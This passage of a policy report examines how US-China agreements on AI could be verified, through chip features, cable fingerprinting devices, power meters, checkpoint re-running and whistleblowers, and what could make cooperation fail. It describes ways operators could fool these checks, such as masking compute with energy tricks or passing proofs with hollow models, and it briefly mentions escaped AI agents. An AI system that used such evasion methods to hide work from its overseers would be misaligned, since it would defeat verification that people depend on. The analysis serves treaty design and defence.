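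However, both sides would have to trust the chip. China would worry that an American designer had built in a back door, and the United States would have the same worry about Huawei's chips. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They expect new built-in features to take several years to reach a meaningful share of AI chips. Earlier research that Ansari cites found that confidential computing, an existing feature, did not yet work on AI chips for jobs spread over several chips, as large training runs are, though Nvidia had suggested adding this in its next generation.

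Separate devices attached to a data centre could be ready sooner, perhaps after several months of focused work by Harack and colleagues' estimate. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed one for the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It would work in four steps:

1. Inspectors monitor the building to make sure that all data entering or leaving it goes through the device.
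2. The device computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each piece of data. The operator keeps the data, and the rival receives only the fingerprints.
3. The rival later picks fingerprints at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a guarded computing facility.
4. The facility repeats the work and reports whether the result matches the operator's declaration.

The operator can read everything the device sends to the rival, because a simple optical part splits the light in the cable and gives each side a copy.

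Random checks work well if the cheating is widespread. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would give a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand, however much data the centre handles. If only one record in 100,000 were false, the same chance would require about 320,000 checks. Such rare cheating could matter, because a finished model may be a terabyte in size, about 1/100,000 of what a single busy 100-gigabit cable can carry in 100 days.

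The device would make it hard to send out the results of secret work, but it would not prevent the work. Someone could still carry a model out on a drive or hide information in ordinary answers to customers. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Harack and colleagues caution that the cost and time needed to install such systems widely are still unclear.

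A power meter is simpler and reveals less about the work, but it is easier to fool. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used Nvidia's older A100 chips to measure how much secret computing a meter would fail to rule out. The energy a chip needs for one operation depends on its voltage, the numbers it multiplies and the format in which it stores them, all of which the operator controls. A dishonest operator can therefore run the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for undeclared work.

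In the worst case, the meter could not rule out secret work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because an A100 can do twice as many operations a second in a simpler number format. A schedule that kept energy use at the expected level could hide at least 41 per cent. With the strictest extra checks, including rerunning the declared work under the same conditions, Kimpson and colleagues reduced the possible hidden share to 5.9 per cent.

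That is still a lot for a country with a million chips. If all of them ran at full speed and the same share of their computing went to secret work, that work could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 20 days. The 5.9 per cent is an upper bound, so a country that cheated might manage much less, but a government relying on meters could not be sure of that.

### Re-running part of the record

During training, developers regularly save copies of a model, called checkpoints. An operator could give inspectors the checkpoints, the training data and the code. The inspectors would pick a random stretch of the run, repeat the training from the checkpoint at its start and see whether they arrived at the next checkpoint.

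Suppose a record has 1,000 stretches and the operator has falsified 50 of them. If inspectors repeat 60 at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false stretch, using only 6 per cent of the original computing power. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes this kind of check as needing little computation but giving only statistical evidence. It can confirm that a declared run took place as described, but it cannot detect an undeclared run, so inspectors would need to combine it with chip counts and network devices.

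An operator might try to invent data that makes a false record pass, or blame mismatches on the small random differences that appear when AI chips repeat a calculation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) addresses this excuse by making a model's answers exactly repeatable. The paper notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has also described software for repeatable calculations, so engineers in both countries may have commercial reasons to build part of what inspectors need.

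Re-running AI work to check it reveals a great deal unless the data is protected, because checkpoints are complete copies of the model. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each government supply computers it trusts. Both sets would repeat the same work under controlled conditions, and the governments would compare the results. If one side had tampered with its computers to hide a violation, the results should differ.

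Companies have started small trials. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network devices and re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a test site at Lucid Computing, a start-up, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. One rack is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips, but published failures are more useful at this stage than another untested design.

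How precise the checks must be depends on the agreement. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every computing job and regularly publish how much of their computing power goes to making AI more capable, with an outside auditor checking the figures. Dean and Larsen think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

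An error of that size would hardly matter if a company had promised to cut its research on more capable AI from 66 to 20 per cent of its computing power, as in their example. But it could hide a breach of a limit on single runs, because six per cent of a million chips is 60,000, twice as many as the secret 100-day run needs. Governments could therefore verify a general slowdown sooner than a strict cap on single runs.

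### People who know

A secret training run needs engineers, managers and technicians, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues suggest confidential programmes through which staff could report specific violations, and interviews in which inspectors look for inconsistent answers. Neither needs new technology, so governments could set them up faster than most technical checks.

Suppose 200 people know about a secret training run and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. With only 20 people, it is 18 per cent. But a government would choose loyal staff and threaten them with prison, so the chances could be much lower. The chances may also fall as AI takes over more research and fewer people need to know what a project is for.

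Whistleblowers can expose almost any kind of violation, including an unreported incident or a faked test. But an employee who talks to a foreign inspector may also reveal trade secrets, and intelligence agencies could use a reporting programme to recruit spies. For reasons like these, Baker and colleagues would limit the programmes to narrow subjects. Intelligence agencies can also look for violations themselves, though they may be unable to share their evidence without exposing how they got it.

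### Weapons

An armed drone that waits for an operator's approval can look exactly like one that does not. The aircraft, camera and radio may be the same, and an army can remove the approval step with a software update the day after inspectors leave. If inspectors read the code, they might learn how the drone recognises targets and therefore how to fool it.

Inspectors could look at procedures instead. An army could show them its manuals, training courses and command posts, and invite them to exercises. If one operator supervises 500 drones that attack within the same minute, nobody is judging each strike, even if the manual requires it. But a well-run exercise is weak evidence of what the army would do in combat.

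Records could provide evidence about real attacks. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that weapons record the information available to the operator and the orders the operator gave. The army would keep the recording, and a fingerprint of it would guard against later changes, much as in the data-centre device. After a suspicious attack, investigators could demand the original. The recording would show that someone pressed a button, but not how carefully they considered it. An army could also claim to have lost the recording.

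Battlefield behaviour is another clue. If drones keep finding and hitting moving targets where jamming has cut their radio links, they may be choosing targets themselves. Investigators would have to rule out other explanations, such as operators steering the drones through fibre-optic cables, as some do in Ukraine. They would also arrive only after people had died, and a state at war is unlikely to let its enemy's investigators in.

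None of this could yet check compliance with the understanding on human involvement that Bessent described in November. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Inspectors would not know what counts as a violation until the governments say which decisions need a human and what that person must do.

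### Too intrusive?

A security official might refuse any device that sends information from an American data centre to Beijing, even if it sends only fingerprints. The Iraqi inspections showed how much inspectors can learn beyond what they are sent to check. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could also hinder innovation and concentrate power, for example if the device that monitors chips can also switch them off. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

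Rivals could limit disclosure by building, inspecting and guarding a neutral data centre together. The operator would bring encrypted data and the inspecting side would bring secret tests. Both would receive the result, but neither would see what the other brought. Harack and colleagues think the centre could use existing confidential-computing chips or fingerprints from network devices. The centre would be a very attractive target for spies because it would handle both countries' most valuable models.

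Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce the need for a shared building. They let someone prove that a calculation followed agreed rules without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* favours such proofs because they do not depend on trusted hardware, but it identifies the amount of computation they require as a central problem. Kimpson and colleagues add that an operator can pass some existing proofs with little computation by using a "hollow" model, so a valid proof may not mean that the declared work ran.

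The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, suggests instead that an AI system could inspect sensitive files and report only whether the agreement was kept, after which its memory would be wiped. The rivals would first have to agree on an AI that neither could have trained to lie. Armies may also refuse to disclose where their computers are. For such cases, Harack and colleagues recommend research into data centres in containers, which inspectors could check and monitor before the army moved them to secret locations.

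Joint development could make rivals more willing to accept these tools, as it did with the Joint Verification Experiment. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification one of the safer subjects for such work. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers call for research that both countries can trust, though they acknowledge that some methods are more mature than others. IFP wants teams to compete for prizes by breaking mock agreements on real chips without being detected. A Chinese team that had tried and failed to fool an American device would have much better reason to trust it than a team that had only the designer's promise.

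### Too late?

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. According to experts cited by Fortune (2026), no company can credibly slow down alone, because it might lose ground to less cautious rivals. But IFP finds that none of the main technical methods for checking an agreement is mature, and that barely 50 people worldwide work on them, even by some optimistic estimates.

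The cost of equipment is another obstacle. IFP says that one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack system more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for testing prototypes tens of millions. These sums are small for a government but large for the research groups that do much of the work. Time may be harder to find than money. If the five years of serious effort estimated by Harack and colleagues had begun when they published in July 2025, they would end in 2030, but a field of 50 people is too small to count as serious effort.

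Governments could still verify a crude agreement much sooner, because inspectors can tell whether a large data centre is switched off without reading any code. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says that a training pause today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work. Without those tools, a strict agreement could still be checked, but it would be very disruptive, with immediate effects on hospitals and businesses that depend on AI.

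Some agreements need much less checking because each side gains by keeping them. A country benefits from securing its models against theft even if its rival leaves its own models unprotected. A government also has its own reason to warn a rival about an escaped AI agent that only the rival can stop. Harack and colleagues judge that states can already verify agreements to pool resources, because a shared institution can show its members how it uses what they contribute.

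A cap on frontier training does not have this advantage if leaders believe that a secret lead would be decisive. Work on verifying such a cap has to begin before anyone agrees to it. IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. The two governments could do this before deciding whether they will ever need the measures.

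## What could make cooperation on AI fail or do harm?

A government may end cooperation over an unrelated dispute, even when both sides are keeping to the agreement. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Two days after she left, China cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States and suspended cooperation in five other fields, including climate change and the drug trade. It did this to punish the United States for the visit, and did not accuse it of breaking the rules of the talks.

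### Political shocks

The military contacts took about two years to come back. Biden and Xi agreed to restore them in November 2023, and the two countries' most senior officers spoke that December. Talks on safety at sea and in the air resumed in April 2024, but regional commanders did not speak until September. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. Some of these came before the suspension, so it cannot explain them all, but for much of that time officers had no regular meeting to discuss them.

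The cancelled safety talks resembled the yearly meetings that the American and Soviet navies kept up through most of the early 1980s. The Soviet navy sailed worldwide and wanted safe encounters as much as the Americans did. But American and Chinese forces mostly meet close to China, where Beijing objects to the American patrols themselves, so rules that make the patrols safer help the United States more. When one side values a channel more, the other side can use the channel as leverage. Nearly all the public proposals for the AI dialogue have come from Washington, which suggests that this channel could have the same weakness.

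Arms sales to Taiwan could also disrupt the AI talks between the United States and China. Andrew Harding of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, noted in September that a White House review was holding up more than $14 billion of arms for the island (Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*). If Trump approves the sale, China could suspend the AI talks, as it suspended nuclear talks with Washington in 2024.

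A change of president can do similar damage without a crisis. American promises to China on AI depend mainly on the president's word, and Trump has already dropped several of Biden's AI policies. The next president takes office in January 2029, just after the Geneva experts are due to finish drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons. China has had the same leader since 2012, so its promises depend more on his judgement than on elections.

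Legislation offers some protection because a president cannot cancel it by executive order. In December 2024 Congress wrote into the annual defence law that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump took office a month later, he cancelled Biden's order on AI but could not cancel this policy the same way. The provision is only a statement of policy, though, with no penalty attached, and it applies only to the United States.

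### Do technical channels last longer?

Engineers sometimes keep working together when their governments are barely speaking. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the American and Russian space agencies kept running the International Space Station and agreed that July to carry each other's crews. The Russian section provided much of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit, and the American section provided most of the electricity, so neither country could leave without putting the station at risk. CERN, whose experiments could continue without Russian institutes, ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024.

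American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories cooperated on something closer to AI safety work. From 1994 their scientists exchanged visits and discussed subjects such as how to guard and account for nuclear material. The exchanges ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. The programme's technical subject and safety purpose could not protect it once American politicians saw Chinese visitors to the laboratories as a threat.

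The safety talks that China cancelled in 2022 were technical too. Channels seem to be protected when both sides would lose something by closing them. Governments lose nothing by suspending a channel that nobody has used, but they would find it hard to give up an AI channel that gave engineers in both countries useful warnings every month.

### Export controls, smuggling and copying

The United States stopped selling its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has adjusted the limit several times since. By May 2026 it had approved sales of Nvidia's H200, but Beijing was holding them up. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society said in a forum published by DigiChina that China's leading AI companies want the computing power, while its security officials do not want to depend on American technology.

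Offering to loosen export controls in return for a safety pact is less likely to work because China is reluctant to accept the chips. Washington could offer better ones, but Harding wants the administration to reject any arrangement that sends China more of the most advanced American chips.

Controls also invite retaliation. China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in many electronic products, and then suspended those restrictions until November 2026 as part of a trade truce. Paul Triolo, in the same forum, warned of a cycle in which every control leads to another. The AI dialogue is part of the economic talks, so a new round of sanctions could stop both. Moving the incident channel to agencies that handle network emergencies would separate it from the trade dispute, though China could still choose to suspend it.

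Chip smuggling would make an agreement harder to check. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is almost five times the 29,000 chips needed for the secret 100-day training run calculated earlier, although the smuggled chips went to many buyers and would be hard to combine.

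If China gave inspectors an honest list of its chips, the list would include the smuggled ones, and American prosecutors could use the serial numbers to trace the sellers. China would therefore have a reason to hide chips even if it meant to keep the agreement. An amnesty for all chips declared by a certain date would remove that reason, but it would also reward the smugglers while Congress is considering bills to close the loopholes they use.

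American companies also accuse Chinese ones of copying their models through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Such accusations make joint testing harder to defend in Washington, because testers also collect large numbers of a model's answers.

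### Would a narrow gap help?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated that in early December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Kimi scored 337 on an index that combines many tests, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before the comparison. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and by this measure it grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open model.

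Other measures give a wider gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* examined hacking ability and found that China's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models lag by an average of 4.4 months on long tasks. All three compare publicly available models. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so nobody outside them knows how far apart the two countries' best systems are.

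A small gap between American and Chinese AI models should make a limit easier to accept, because a freeze would not leave China far behind. It also means that neither government can be sure which country will lead when an agreement takes effect, so both have reason to make the rules fair. But the United States has more chips, and a cap on computing power set at China's level would require it to give up far more than a cap set at its own. The governments would therefore argue over what to equalise.

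A close race can also make everyone less careful. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. If an American company were three months ahead and spent an extra four months testing a model, it would expect a similar Chinese model to reach the market first.

The two governments' actions so far give little support to the hope that parity will lead to negotiations. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, was 130 days behind the best closed models by Raschka's count. Trump called the company's success a "wake-up call". That April his administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier export rules, and no AI talks followed that year.

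A large American lead in AI hacking had more effect. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos, a model that is very good at hacking. According to Lee, Chinese officials were sceptical at first but then began to worry that American companies could develop such tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese networks exposed. That gave Beijing a reason to want rules on misuse and crisis communication.

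The country ahead in AI has less reason to want rules. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported Trump's warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. A gap in abilities may therefore lead the weaker side to negotiate while making the stronger side less willing to offer anything. Two episodes are too few to settle this, and a better test would come if a Chinese laboratory took a clear lead and Washington had to choose between negotiating and spending more.

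### How far could AI move in two years?

The experts drafting the Geneva instrument on autonomous weapons have until the end of 2028. One way to gauge how much AI might change by then is the time horizon, a measure from METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, the length would double about 6.7 times in two years, a roughly 100-fold increase. Slower estimates give much smaller increases.

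| Doubling time | Basis | Doublings in two years | Growth | A 27-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues' latest estimate | 6.7 | About 100 times | 69 working weeks |
| 5.5 months | Mozilla's estimate for closed models | 4.4 | About 21 times | 14 working weeks |
| 7 months | METR's original trend, 2019 to 2025 | 3.4 | About 11 times | 7 working weeks |

These are extrapolations. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that the trend is sensitive to the choice of tasks, and that people had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the set it used then. For the rest, it estimated how long a person would need. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of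 2.3 in either direction, but at the fastest rate an error of that size shifts the forecast by only about four months.

Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the figures for 26 models on 228 tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early progress was therefore less impressive than it looked. Beyond 30 minutes, however, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling, so the finding casts less doubt on the recent trend.

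Real jobs are messier than test tasks, so AI may do worse at them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. One projection was that AI could complete tasks 26.7 hours long 80 per cent of the time. That length was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes. Naam found that the gap was growing.

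AI progress could also speed up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, judges that AI has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research, though a shortage of computing power for experiments may slow the research later.

AI's ability to complete longer software tasks does not translate directly into better weapons, since a drone also needs sensors, batteries and a factory. But even if progress follows the slowest row of the table, today's examples would look dated by 2028. The drafters can keep their text from going out of date by describing what a weapon does, such as choosing a target without a person, and leaving out the size or type of model inside it.

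Diplomats can also move quickly when leaders want a result. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators completed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water in less than two weeks. They had years of failed talks to build on, and they left out underground tests, a ban on which would have required inspections on each other's territory. Governments that wanted a quick deal on AI could likewise prepare drafts now and leave the hardest subjects for later, but some of the danger would remain.

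### Companies with their own interests

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down together and spend more effort on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in California, claiming that the companies had made an illegal agreement that will reduce the value of their subscriptions (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

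The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing on a pace, but not to one company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. American antitrust law treats firms that agree on a choice differently from firms that make the same choice separately, so the plaintiffs will have to show that a series of public statements amounted to an agreement.

If the plaintiffs succeed, a safety defense may not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which the society argued led to dangerous work. The court held that Congress should decide whether competition is good for safety. Even if the suit fails, company lawyers may advise their clients not to discuss slowing down with one another.

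Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies need not wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, because the companies could use it to collude. A president could instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The first Trump administration used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. But Trump has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", so he is unlikely to use it for this.

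The suit hinders voluntary restraint more than it hinders a treaty. If the US government ordered every company to obey a limit agreed with China, the companies would be following the law and would not need a private agreement. Without such an order, American diplomats cannot promise Beijing a voluntary slowdown, because the companies may not be free to arrange one.

China's government has more power over its companies than the American government has over its own, but not complete control. Smuggled chips kept reaching Chinese buyers while Beijing was discouraging purchases of legal ones. Either Beijing could not stop the smuggling or it chose not to. American negotiators would want to know which before relying on a Chinese promise about private laboratories.

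### The case against cooperating

Harding objects that an agreement may restrain only the side that keeps it. He wants American officials to "remain skeptical" of AI guardrails that nobody can enforce or verify, and would judge summits by what China does afterwards. In September he noted that China's promised purchases of American soybeans had only recently picked up, and that a deal for Boeing aircraft was reportedly collapsing. In an earlier paper, *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), he cited industrial espionage and chip smuggling as reasons to doubt that China would keep an agreement. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew after Moscow signed a treaty banning such weapons, is a stronger precedent for his case.

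Harding's objection is right about secret limits on training, at least until inspectors can check them, but it is weaker against a channel for reporting incidents. Buying soybeans costs China money, whereas warning the United States about an escaped AI agent may spare China a retaliation. Experience could settle the question, because American agencies will sometimes detect a Chinese AI accident on their own and can check whether China also sent a warning. If they find several serious accidents in a row and China has reported none, Harding's objection will have proved right about the channel too.

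Critics also fear that talks give the rival time. Harding quotes analysts who estimate that the United States has 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that no longer lacks computing power. If Washington delayed new controls for two years to protect a dialogue, it would use up most of that time. It has not obviously done so, since it tightened chip controls in November, when the next AI session was due. If officials repeatedly postponed controls in the weeks before a summit, that would be a warning sign. Internal records would be the best evidence of such delays, but announcement dates would give outsiders a clue.

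The remaining fear is that American specialists will give away know-how. A meeting where engineers explained how to get the most out of a model could help a competitor. But the copying that Anthropic described went through customer accounts, which exist whether or not the governments talk. Chinese companies can also read published research and hire experienced staff. A discussion of who may delay a model's release would add little to what they learn this way. To settle the point, investigators would have to trace how particular techniques reached Chinese laboratories and count those that came through official exchanges.

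Bessent's general reply to such critics is that rivals can cooperate on risk without trusting each other. In his November speech, quoted by The Straits Times, he spoke of reconciling "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". That is a fair defence of the modest steps taken so far, but it would not justify a cap on American models if nobody could check that China was keeping to it too.

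### Deals over other states' heads

Some people worry that the two governments will cooperate at Taiwan's expense. Feifei Hung of the Asia Society argued in the DigiChina forum that Taiwan's future increasingly depends on negotiations in which it has no seat. Trump has called arms sales to the island "a very good negotiating chip". If Beijing offered a better AI agreement in exchange for a longer delay to the $14 billion arms package, Taiwan would be harmed for the benefit of others. Harding, who distrusts talks for other reasons, calls delaying arms sales at China's request a "grave strategic miscalculation".

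Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies replied in the same forum that Taiwan is hard to ignore because US ambitions in AI depend on Taiwanese chip factories. Taiwan's government also stops TSMC from taking its most advanced production methods abroad. This gives Taiwan some bargaining power over chips, but it is less clear that Taiwan can use that power to get weapons or a seat at the talks.

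Other countries have smaller versions of the same complaint. When an OpenAI model entered an Australian government service in June, Australia most needed a warning, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have provided one. Triolo suggests that Washington consider letting China use powerful models defensively, to better protect China's critical infrastructure. If Washington did this for China first, smaller states with weaker defences could become the easiest targets.

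Defenders of two-power talks can answer that multilateral talks are slow. The 128 members of the CCW needed more than a decade to agree to draft a text, while two governments can set up a warning line without the others' consent. A channel that carries only warnings also does other countries no harm. The complaint becomes serious if Washington and Beijing start deciding who else may buy chips or build large models, as the superpowers largely decided who could have nuclear weapons.

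The texts published so far contain no such rules. Outsiders can check later texts for them, and can compare the dates of Taiwan's arms deliveries with those of the talks. The two governments could also address part of the criticism, without giving up much, by promising to pass a warning on to any third country if an escaped system reaches it.
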